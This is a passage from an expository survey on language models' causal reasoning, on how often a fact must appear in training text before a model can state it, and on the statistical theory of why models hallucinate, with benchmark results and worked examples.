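The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Return to the invented hospital, and suppose a program can bet that an asthmatic patient will die. The bet is worth making only if the risk is above 10 per cent. Experimenters tell the program that a share m of the patients come from a place where nobody dies, while the rest get ordinary care, under which the risk is r. The overall risk is (1 − m)r, so a program that always decides correctly stops betting when

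(1 − m)r = 0.1.

If the program stops at m = 2/3, then r = 0.30, which is the probability of death under do(ordinary care). A program that used the observed risk of 7.5 per cent would never have made the bet. The experimenters can therefore work out a causal quantity from the program's decisions.

Several assumptions limit the theorem. The changes must cover the variables relevant to the reward, and the agent must be able to tell which change has occurred. There must be no single decision that is best in every environment. The agent's decision must also not affect the other variables that determine its reward, so the theorem covers a program that bets on patients but not one that treats them.

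The theorem implies that an agent must have a causal model if it is robust to all these changes. The shifted tests in earlier sections show that language models often are not, so the theorem doesn't establish that they have causal models. It also implies that an agent without the right causal knowledge will do badly under some change, however well it did before. The theorem doesn't specify how an agent gets that knowledge, which could come from running experiments or from reading about other people's.

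### Recent tests of data analysis and experiments

Two tests from 2026 require models to do more than answer causal questions in words. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives a model a story, a table of data and tools to analyse it. Some questions cannot be answered from the data, and the correct response is to say so. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields, while a hidden property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The effect of irrigation on erosion is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it without further assumptions.

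Every model correctly extracted the causal structure from the stories. On questions scored as right or wrong, including those where the model should abstain, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 per cent in an exam modelled on real datasets and 90.4 per cent in a harder one. The weakest model scored 47.4 per cent in the harder exam. The most common reasoning error was treating an effect as identifiable when it wasn't. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

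This error usually involved a variable like the subsidy, which affects erosion only through irrigation. Economists use such variables to estimate effects, but they add an assumption, such as that irrigation affects every field equally. The models often left out such an assumption, which is a different mistake from taking a correlation for a cause.

In *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a model must find out why a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse, is failing. It has 15 experiments and about 25 controls to choose from. The controls have realistic names, but the simulation assigns their causal roles at random, so knowledge from text is an unreliable guide. A repair counts only if it works and the model explains the cause. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43 per cent of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent. Google's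 Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4 per cent, although it scored up to 90 per cent on a companion test that specified the causal question.

A simple script that ranks the controls by their correlation with the output and then tests them found a working repair in about half the systems. Astra found one in 53 per cent. This is a poor result for the models, but it doesn't show that correlation alone is enough, because the script also runs experiments.

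Chen and colleagues recorded where the attempts failed. Astra tested a control that acted on the cause in 94 per cent of the systems, and in 89 per cent it also tried changing that control in the helpful direction. For Opus 5.5 the figures were 59 and 44 per cent. The observed correlation points the wrong way in some of the systems, so Opus's results are consistent with it sometimes relying too much on correlations. The standard set-up showed each model only its latest result and its own notes, and giving Opus the full history raised its rate of working repairs by 13 points. No model repaired more than 6 per cent of the systems with two independent causes.

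Newer models aren't always better at causal tasks. In *CausalGame* (2026), a set of 14 interactive games, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6 points and the older Opus 4.5 averaged 67.6, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Which version of the claim holds

Evidence suggests that predicting text can take a model beyond association, contrary to one reading of "correlation instead of causation." Text includes the results of interventions. Models from 2025 could carry out a causal discovery method on meaningless variables, and GPT-6 Astra can usually determine whether data can settle a causal question.

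A narrower version of the claim is well supported. Training rewards any pattern that helps prediction, so a model may learn an association where a cause was wanted. The clearest example is the RoBERTa model that failed on reworded claims. A high score on causal questions also does not guarantee success in an unfamiliar system, as Gemini's results in *ACED* show. Both kinds of evidence come from artificial problems, so it is unknown how often 2026 models mistake correlations for causes in ordinary use.

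A language model is now unlikely to make the asthma rule's mistake, because so many people have written about it. Caruana and colleagues worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, and suggested that pregnant women with pneumonia might also appear to be at low risk because they get extra care. A model is more likely to misread such a pattern if the records contain it and no text explains it.

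## How often a fact appears in training text and whether a model can state it

Few facts are written about as often as the asthma rule. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted documents in the training text of several open models to measure how often a fact must appear before a model can state it.

### Counting documents about Dante

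One of their examples is the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", with "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy" as accepted answers. A search for the word "Florence" would also turn up Florence Nightingale. They therefore used entity linking, in which a program matches each name in a text to an entry in a database of people, places and things. The count takes three steps:

1. The program goes through the training text and lists the documents that mention each entity. For 2.1 terabytes of text, this took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.
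2. It links the question and its accepted answers in the same way. The most common entity among the answers becomes the answer entity, here Florence. The question entity is the one that shares the most documents with it, here Dante.
3. It counts the documents that mention both. Kandpal and colleagues call these relevant documents.

They dropped questions with a count of zero as probable linking errors, so their results don't cover facts that the training text lacks altogether.

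The models then had to answer the questions without any text to consult. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25 per cent to above 55 per cent as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000, or about ten percentage points per tenfold increase. A gain of that size takes 90 more documents when starting from 10, but 9,000 more when starting from 1,000. The trend was similar on Natural Questions, a second collection, and for the smaller GPT-Neo models. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier.

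A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where Dante was born. Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained some useful information but not enough. Their precision figure of about 60 per cent counts both groups.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that overcounting of this kind makes models look slower to learn than they are, but the effect on the trend may be small. If, at every level of frequency, a third of the relevant documents state the fact, dividing all the counts by three shifts the curve by about half an order of magnitude and leaves its slope unchanged. The slope would mislead only if the share differed between rare and common facts, and a sample of 300 documents is too small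 to settle that in detail.

### Removing documents and adding facts

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. They took questions that five people had answered and compared each person's answer with those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. But they had the supporting Wikipedia text in front of them. The result therefore suggests that the rare questions were clear and answerable, but it doesn't show whether they were harder to answer from memory.

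Fame alone doesn't explain the pattern either. The number of documents that mention only the question entity, or only the answer entity, also correlates with accuracy, but not among pairs that share fewer than five documents. Other factors could still contribute. For example, Badhe and colleagues point out that tokenizers break rare names into long strings of fragments, which could make a name harder to learn at any given frequency.

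Kandpal and colleagues therefore tried an intervention. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency level, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained the model again. The deletions removed about 30 per cent of C4, because a pair of common entities can appear together in very many documents.

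Accuracy fell sharply on well-documented facts and hardly at all on rare ones. This is what one would expect if documents matter, because the original model's accuracy on rare facts was already too low to fall much further. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can state a common fact because of the documents about it, but it gives almost no direct evidence that a few more documents would have taught the model a rare fact.

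The experiment also lacked a control: a third model, trained after a random deletion of the same size, would have shown how much of the drop came from the smaller collection. The second model was trained on less text, for 30 per cent fewer steps, and was slightly worse overall. To account for this, Kandpal and colleagues looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would do worse on those too.

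Later experiments test rare facts directly by adding facts to the training text instead of removing them. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) added biographies to ordinary training text at different frequencies. Models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer during training, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* trained models with 360 million parameters on text that included made-up facts. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000 exposures.

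These two results make it much safer to interpret the original correlation as causal. They don't establish how many times a model must encounter a fact to learn it, and there may be no fixed number. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) notes that the moment a model learns a fact may not be clearly definable, and instead measures how accuracy changes with the number of encounters.

*What the Loss Curve Misses* was mainly about a cheaper way to train models, with numbers stored in four bits instead of sixteen. At the end of training on natural text with inserted biographies, the four-bit models were up to 17 percentage points behind the sixteen-bit models in stating facts from the biographies. The gap was largest for facts encountered about 32 times. Average loss on held-out web text, the usual check on training, could not fully reflect this delay in learning because that text contained none of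 the biographies.

### How large would a model have to be?

Larger models did better on rare facts as well as common ones. Kandpal and colleagues took the Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and fitted a straight line to the accuracy of the BLOOM models:

accuracy = a + b × log<sub>10</sub>(number of parameters).

The fit was close, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would mean that every point lies on the line). The researchers extended the line and estimated that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters (a quintillion) to match people or a strong system trained for the task. Their introduction instead gives one quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) for "competitive" accuracy. They don't reconcile the two figures, although an appendix notes that the required size varies with the test and the family of models.

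This kind of fit can easily produce a thousandfold gap between estimates because it estimates the exponent of the parameter count. Going from BLOOM-176B to 10<sup>18</sup> parameters takes 6.8 tenfold increases, and going to 10<sup>15</sup> takes 3.8. A line 1.8 times as steep would therefore turn the first estimate into the second.

The fit supports claims only about the models it includes. Between 560 million and 176 billion parameters, a range of 2.5 tenfold steps, each tenfold increase brought a roughly equal gain. R² measures how closely the line fits those points, and doesn't show whether larger models would follow it. The line can't hold at every size, since it would eventually pass 100 per cent.

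An invented example shows how far off a straight-line extrapolation can be, even when the line fits the data well. Suppose that accuracy follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve and rises from 5 to 25 per cent over five models, evenly spaced on a log scale across BLOOM's range of parameter counts. A straight line fitted to the five points has an R² of 0.96 and reaches 60 per cent at about 7 quadrillion parameters, while the true curve reaches 60 per cent at about 19 trillion.

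Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, did fit an S-shaped curve. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the references for accuracy and relevance. Across 16 of the models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

score = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where z = 1.48 log<sub>10</sub> P + 0.46 log<sub>10</sub> S − 5.19.

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The formula accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

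The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are very large, but only about 20 to 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

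S is a weak proxy for how often any one reference appeared in a model's training text. Smith and colleagues had no access to that text, and they acknowledge that S also reflects how many different facts a topic has. A model asked about climate change can name any ten of a million works, while a model asked about rural dropout has to name ten of about 32. Rural dropout would therefore be harder even if each of its papers appeared in the training text as often as each paper on climate change.

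Current models also answer many more questions about obscure facts than one might expect from BLOOM's generation. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 long-tail questions that can have more than one verified answer. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave complete answers 5.48 per cent of the time on average, compared with 52.38 per cent for the best open model with more than a trillion. That model has fewer than a quadrillion parameters. Size is unlikely to be the only difference, because the largest models are often also newer and better trained.

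Kandpal and colleagues doubted that collecting more text, the other obvious remedy, would help much, because facts that are scarce in one of the collections they examined are usually scarce in the others. When they ranked the TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each collection, the rankings from any two collections had a correlation between 0.87 and 0.97.

### Popularity and newer counts

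Few developers publish their training text, so researchers often need a substitute for document counts. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. They used it to test ten models, including GPT-3.

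Models again answered questions about popular subjects more accurately, and model size made little difference for unpopular ones. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15 and 16 per cent, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19 per cent. Mallen and colleagues concluded that scaling mostly helps with popular knowledge.

Some of that 15 per cent probably comes from guessing. For questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high and unrelated to popularity, apparently because models could guess from the name. Models also tended to give the most common answer when few were possible, such as "red" for a colour. These shortcuts work even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. They keep scores on rare facts above zero and may make frequency look less important than it is.

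Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models did substantially better on their rare questions. The two studies defined "rare" differently. Mallen and colleagues suspected that earlier work had relied on questions about popular subjects, and many TriviaQA questions do ask about facts that have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents.

Two studies from 2025 returned to counting, using open models and their exact training text. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 models on English Wikipedia after labelling every mention of every entity, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. At least 97 per cent of the passages retrieved with these labels mentioned the intended entity, compared with as few as 27 per cent of those found by searching for its name and aliases. These figures aren't comparable with the 60 per cent above,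 because a passage can mention the right entity without stating the fact in question.

The number of passages containing both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy on PopQA better than page views or counts of either entity alone. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 such passages, but hardly any better on facts with fewer. This agrees with Mallen and colleagues, but the largest model had only a billion parameters, so the result may not extend to models a thousand times larger.

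In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted documents for 1,197 facts in the training text of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They asked the model about each fact in 12 languages and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of a correct answer. This probability must be an average over many facts of similar frequency, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual facts.

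They also looked for the document count that best separates the facts OLMo could state from those it couldn't. For English the best cut-off was 108 documents, which classified 82 per cent of the facts correctly. Predicting success every time would have done almost as well, because OLMo answered about 80 per cent of the English questions correctly. The cut-offs for languages such as Arabic and Greek, 3,485 and 483 documents, are more informative, since OLMo got far fewer of those questions right.

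The model correctly stated some facts in a language even when they were rare in that language's training text. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to transfer from English, mainly for names that look much the same in both languages. Someone asking about a person in Catalan may benefit from English documents about that person, though the effect was limited to certain kinds of fact.

### Learning and forgetting during pretraining

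Document counts describe the training text as a whole, but a model is trained on it a little at a time. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how models learn facts from one training step to the next. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo and inserted passages about things that don't exist, such as a fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, once every 100 steps, and others appeared only once.

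After each appearance, the probability of the right words jumped. It then sank again as the model trained on other text. A model builds up a fact from many small gains, each of which it partly loses before the next. To describe the loss, Chang and colleagues measured what share of the gain was left t steps after its peak, and found that

share lost between t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub> ≈ a × log(t<sub>2</sub>/t<sub>1</sub>).

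Every doubling of the time therefore removes the same share of the original gain. A version of the model already trained on 500 billion tokens forgot the exact wording faster when the inserted passage was identical each time (a = 0.25) than when it was reworded (a = 0.21). Identical copies gave a bigger jump, but both kinds ended at about the same level. Chang and colleagues see this as one reason why removing duplicates from training text helps. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each passage than the 1-billion one. A model that had already read 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had read 170 billion.

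If the gain from each encounter with a fact fades to zero after a certain number of steps, gains cannot accumulate for a fact that appears less often than that. Chang and colleagues use "learnability threshold" for the longest gap between encounters at which gains still accumulate. The table uses invented numbers to show the level at which the total gain settles, measured just before the next encounter. It assumes that each gain disappears after 100,000 steps, with 1 − log t/log 100,000 of it left t steps after an encounter, and that gains from separate encounters add up.

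| The fact appears every | Total, in units of one fresh gain |
|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 8.4 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.7 |
| 100,000 steps or more | 0 |

More training at the same rate wouldn't change these totals, because the model would lose old gains as fast as it made new ones. On this account, learning depends on how densely a fact appears in the text, and the total count matters only because denser facts also have higher counts. Kandpal and colleagues could not have separated density from count, because the two are proportional within a single collection.

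OLMo's progress during training fits the account reasonably well. Liu and colleagues found that its accuracy on the English facts reached about 80 per cent after 209 billion tokens and barely improved between then and 1.7 trillion. By that point the model had presumably been trained on about eight times as many mentions of each fact. But many of the facts are easy, such as the capital of France, and the fifth that it still got wrong may have been hard for other reasons.

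The threshold is conjecture. Chang and colleagues estimated the point of complete forgetting by extending a fitted line, which carries the same risk as extending the line through the BLOOM scores. They also call the pattern a power law. Under a true power law, a gain would shrink without ever reaching zero, so there would be no strict threshold, and some facts would simply build up too slowly to be useful.

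Gottesman and colleagues' results also don't fit a sharp threshold. Their billion-parameter model learned 8 per cent of the facts that had appeared 1 to 10 times between two checks, and forgot 5.2 per cent of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. Lucky guesses could explain some of this apparent learning and forgetting. The wording of the mentions also seemed to matter. Among very frequent facts, those the model got right had more often appeared with both names spelled out, rather than with "he" or "the 47th president" in place of a name.

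None of these tests can distinguish a fact the model has not stored from one it has stored but cannot retrieve. A 2026 study, covered in a later section, found that models often store rare facts they fail to state.

### Looking the answer up

A model that can't state a fact from memory may still answer correctly when given text that contains it. Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models about 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding the answer to each question in Natural Questions. Accuracy rose dramatically, most of all on rare facts. The models now did best on questions with the fewest relevant documents, as people had in the earlier check. The models' weakness on rare facts had come from missing knowledge, not from trouble understanding the questions.

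In practice, a system has to search for the right paragraph. Kandpal and colleagues next used BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and gave the models its top three results. The models did better than they did without the passages at every level of frequency, and again gained most on rare facts. The search worked slightly less well for rare facts, so adding passages did not completely remove the dependence on frequency.

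Mallen and colleagues showed that a search can also make a model's answers worse. They compared the answers GPT-3 gave to the PopQA questions from memory with those it gave after reading one retrieved paragraph.

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Giving GPT-3 the paragraph raised its accuracy from 34 to 41 per cent overall, but on one question in ten it turned a right answer into a wrong one. The paragraph contained the right answer in only 14 per cent of those cases, compared with 88 per cent of the cases where it helped. Most of the harmed answers were about popular subjects, where GPT-3 needed little help.

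They then searched only for unpopular subjects. For each kind of relationship, they used a set of practice questions to find the number of page views below which searching improved accuracy. The best version scored 46.5 per cent, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike. For popular subjects, this version had GPT-3 write its own background paragraph before answering. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little from selective searching, because they could state so few facts without it that searching was nearly always the better choice.

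According to the table, a model that chose perfectly between memory and search would have answered 51 per cent of the questions correctly. Page views are a crude guide to that choice, and they are available only when the question names something with a Wikipedia article. A question that describes an unfamiliar rash, for example, has no page views.

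## Facts seen once and why models guess

A model that doesn't know a fact can say so, but models often make up an answer instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call such plausible but false statements hallucinations. One theory ties the rate of hallucination to the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. It starts from the older problem of estimating the chance of meeting something new.

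### Estimating the chance of something new

Suppose someone writes down the first ten birds to visit a garden: robin, sparrow, robin, wren, blackbird, sparrow, robin, heron, blackbird, sparrow. How likely is the next bird to be a species not yet on the list? Alan Turing's estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of observations that are of species seen exactly once. The wren and the heron were each seen once, so the estimate is 2/10, or 20 per cent.

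This is because, if any one bird is taken off the list, its species still appears among the other nine unless the bird is the wren or the heron. Two of the ten birds would therefore have been new species given the rest, and the eleventh should be a new species about as often.

The estimate assumes independent observations from a source that doesn't change, and with ten birds it is very rough. Kalai and colleagues cite a guarantee that, with a million observations, the estimate is within about half a percentage point of the true value at least 95 per cent of the time. A long tail keeps the estimate high even in large collections. In Feldman's example of 50,000 items, about 17 per cent of the training examples were singletons, so about 17 per cent of further examples would be of items missing from the training set.

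### From missing facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) applied the estimate to facts in text. One example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular café last Tuesday. People post such things all the time, so a model that predicts text well has to give sentences like this some probability. When the model generates text, it will therefore produce some of these sentences, and nearly all of them will be false, because its training text doesn't include what most people had for lunch.

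The result concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Suppose a language model generates each of 1,000 statements with a probability of one in a million. It is calibrated on that group if the statements together make up a thousandth of what people write. One of them could account for the whole thousandth, and the other 999 could be false.

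Kalai and Vempala make four main assumptions:

1. Each document contains at most one fact, and the documents are independent draws from an unchanging source.
2. Everything in the training text is true.
3. False statements of the relevant kind vastly outnumber true ones.
4. Given the training text, all the statements missing from it are equally likely to be true.

Then, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

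hallucination rate ≥ share of singletons − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents and miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated, on a scale from 0 to 1. By Turing's estimate, the share of singletons is close to the share of future facts that the training text lacks. A calibrated model gives roughly that much probability to statements it has not met, and under the third and fourth assumptions almost all of them are false.

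The first two assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, so real error rates could be higher. The theory does not explain errors on facts that appear several times. Kalai and Vempala expect these facts to include references to articles, since even an uncited paper usually appears on CVs and in several indexes. They suggest that models invent references for some other reason, such as limited capacity. In the previous section's experiments, models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, which also suggests that actual error rates can be well above the theory's minimum.

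### A worked case with birthdays

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They call a fact arbitrary if its right answer is, in effect, a random draw from a set of possible answers and has no connection with the answers to other questions. A birthday is close to this. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Their Theorem 2 states that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

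error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

They summarise this by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The correction terms lower that figure. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so 2/E is about half a percentage point. The next term depends on the amount of data. The table assumes a perfectly calibrated model, so δ is zero.

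| Training examples | Term that depends on N, in percentage points | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 19.3% |

The proof uses the model to classify statements about people's birthdays as true or false. Half of the statements are true and half give a random wrong date. A statement is classified as true if the model gives its date a probability above 1/364. If a person's birthday is not in the training text, the model's probabilities have no connection with the real date, so it misclassifies statements about that person half the time on average. If such people make up 20 per cent of the questions, they add 10 percentage points to the classification error rate. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it generates answers is at least about twice its classification error rate, so these people account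 for an error rate of at least about 20 per cent in generated answers.

A simple calibrated program comes close to the minimum error rate. It memorises every birthday in the training text and picks a random date for everyone else. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1 per cent. It gets every singleton right and errs only on people whose birthdays never appeared. The number of singletons only indicates how many such people there are. A real model that also fails to learn the singletons will make more errors.

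### Why later training can remove the errors

The theorem applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. A base model produces "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training text, and obituary writers rarely say that they don't know when the person was born.

Pretraining also pushes δ towards zero. If a model put too much total probability on the answers it favours, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would lower the cross-entropy loss. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

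A model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer makes no errors, but it loses calibration. Suppose the training text always gives a date and 20 per cent of questions concern people the text doesn't cover. A model that answers "I don't know" to all of those questions has a δ of 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate and leaves no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that uses a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

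### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists partly because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even guessing a birthday at random, which earns an average of 1/365 of a point, scores better than abstaining.

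The remedy they propose is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and state the threshold t in the question. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The table gives this score for four levels of confidence. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
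|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Suppose two models both know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 300, while the second guesses and gets 30 right. With one point per correct answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the second model scores 730 and the first 700, even though the second gave 270 false answers. Deducting a point for each wrong answer lowers the second model's score to 460.

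Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA (difficult science questions) and SWE-bench (programming tasks). The tenth gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains made-up details. Separate tests for hallucination exist, but Kalai and colleagues expect them to have little influence while the best-known tests reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, repeats the argument and proposes "open-rubric" versions of existing tests, which would state their penalties.

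The arithmetic is not in dispute, but it does not show how much of today's guessing comes from these tests. OpenAI acknowledges in *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the 2025 paper, that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. Their effect depends on how far developers train and select models for high scores. A penalty in training can change behaviour, as it did when Yang and colleagues penalised needless tool calls. But a model can learn to abstain at the right times only if its internal activity indicates when it is likely to be wrong.

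### Experiments that vary repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link to singletons ("monofacts" in their title) by controlling how often facts recurred in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 of its own. As the share of singletons in the training data went from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

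That is half the rise expected in a calibrated model, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it. The bigram models also had their own source of error, since they could attach one film's director to another film's star. A training set with more singletons contains more distinct films to mix up.

Miao and Kearns also trained two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, which are older and much smaller than current models, on made-up biographies. Again, the models made fewer false statements when the training data contained fewer singletons. In another test, they repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times in the last third of training, to make the models overconfident about them. This cut the hallucination rate by roughly 40 per cent in the small version of T5. In both versions of GPT-2, it increased hallucination, while repeating biographies at the start of training reduced it by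 8 to 10 per cent.

Even the 40 per cent cut would hardly help someone asking about an obscure person. It occurred when the model wrote freely and could keep to the people it had learned most about. When the researchers asked for particular facts, the model was about as accurate as before the repetition began, while a model without the repetition kept improving.

Could a model avoid hallucination simply by being miscalibrated? Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that this is not enough. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Assuming that facts are scarce and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, they show that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

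hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU)).

Here K is the largest possible number of facts, U is the number of unseen statements, and δ, which stood for miscalibration above, is the chance that the bound fails. If K/U is one in 10,000 and δ is 0.01, at least 99 per cent of the probability the model gives to new statements goes to false ones. The formula doesn't include calibration. The bound doesn't apply to a model that abstains, because it makes no new statements.

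Das and Srivastava also trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that hallucination closely tracked innovation. But they counted an output as a hallucination if a person or a language model judged that it was not a review, so the experiment mostly measured whether the text made sense.

### Facts that follow from other facts

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true fails for many rare facts. Kalai and Vempala exclude facts they call systematic, such as 572 < 120,523. Probably no one had ever written that inequality down, but anyone who knows how numbers work can see that it is true. Likewise, the dose of a common drug for a child who weighs 23.7 kilograms may appear nowhere in the training text, but a model can calculate it from the dose per kilogram, whereas it has no way to calculate a person's birthday.

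Many facts are between these extremes. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under the original assumptions a model could hardly ever make a discovery, because a true new statement would be as improbable as any false one. They add a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a chance between α and β of being true. The expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations among the frontier statements a model generates is then between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If α is 10 per cent and β is 30 per cent, the ratio is between 1 to 9 and 3 to 7.

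They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. A proposal counted as a discovery if it exactly matched an answer dated after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries in two families of models. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. The repetition that Miao and Kearns recommend to reduce hallucination may therefore also reduce a model's ability to propose something new and true.

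Models also give false answers for reasons other than rarity. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although a word's spelling is not an arbitrary fact. DeepSeek-R1, which generates thinking before it answers, counted the letters reliably.

A model can search for arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues note that search does not fix the scoring problem, because a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. A uniform penalty would treat a wrong birthday the same as a wrong dose. They write that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

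## Knowledge and skills that fail when the wording or the answer is unusual

A model that gets a rare fact wrong may never have stored it, or may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for both failures with a question set called WikiProfile. They conclude that the strongest models had stored nearly all the facts in the set but often could not retrieve them.

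### Storing a fact and retrieving it

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One is that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name appears and check whether it continues with the name. In a second test, they add a direct question to the end of the same text. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes either test.

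The recall test has four questions, which the model answers without seeing the article. Two ask which bassist formed Love and Money with the members of Friends Again, one in the article's wording and one in more conversational wording. The other two ask which band Paterson formed with them. The model answers each question eight times and passes it if more than half of the gradable answers are right. It has to pass all four questions.

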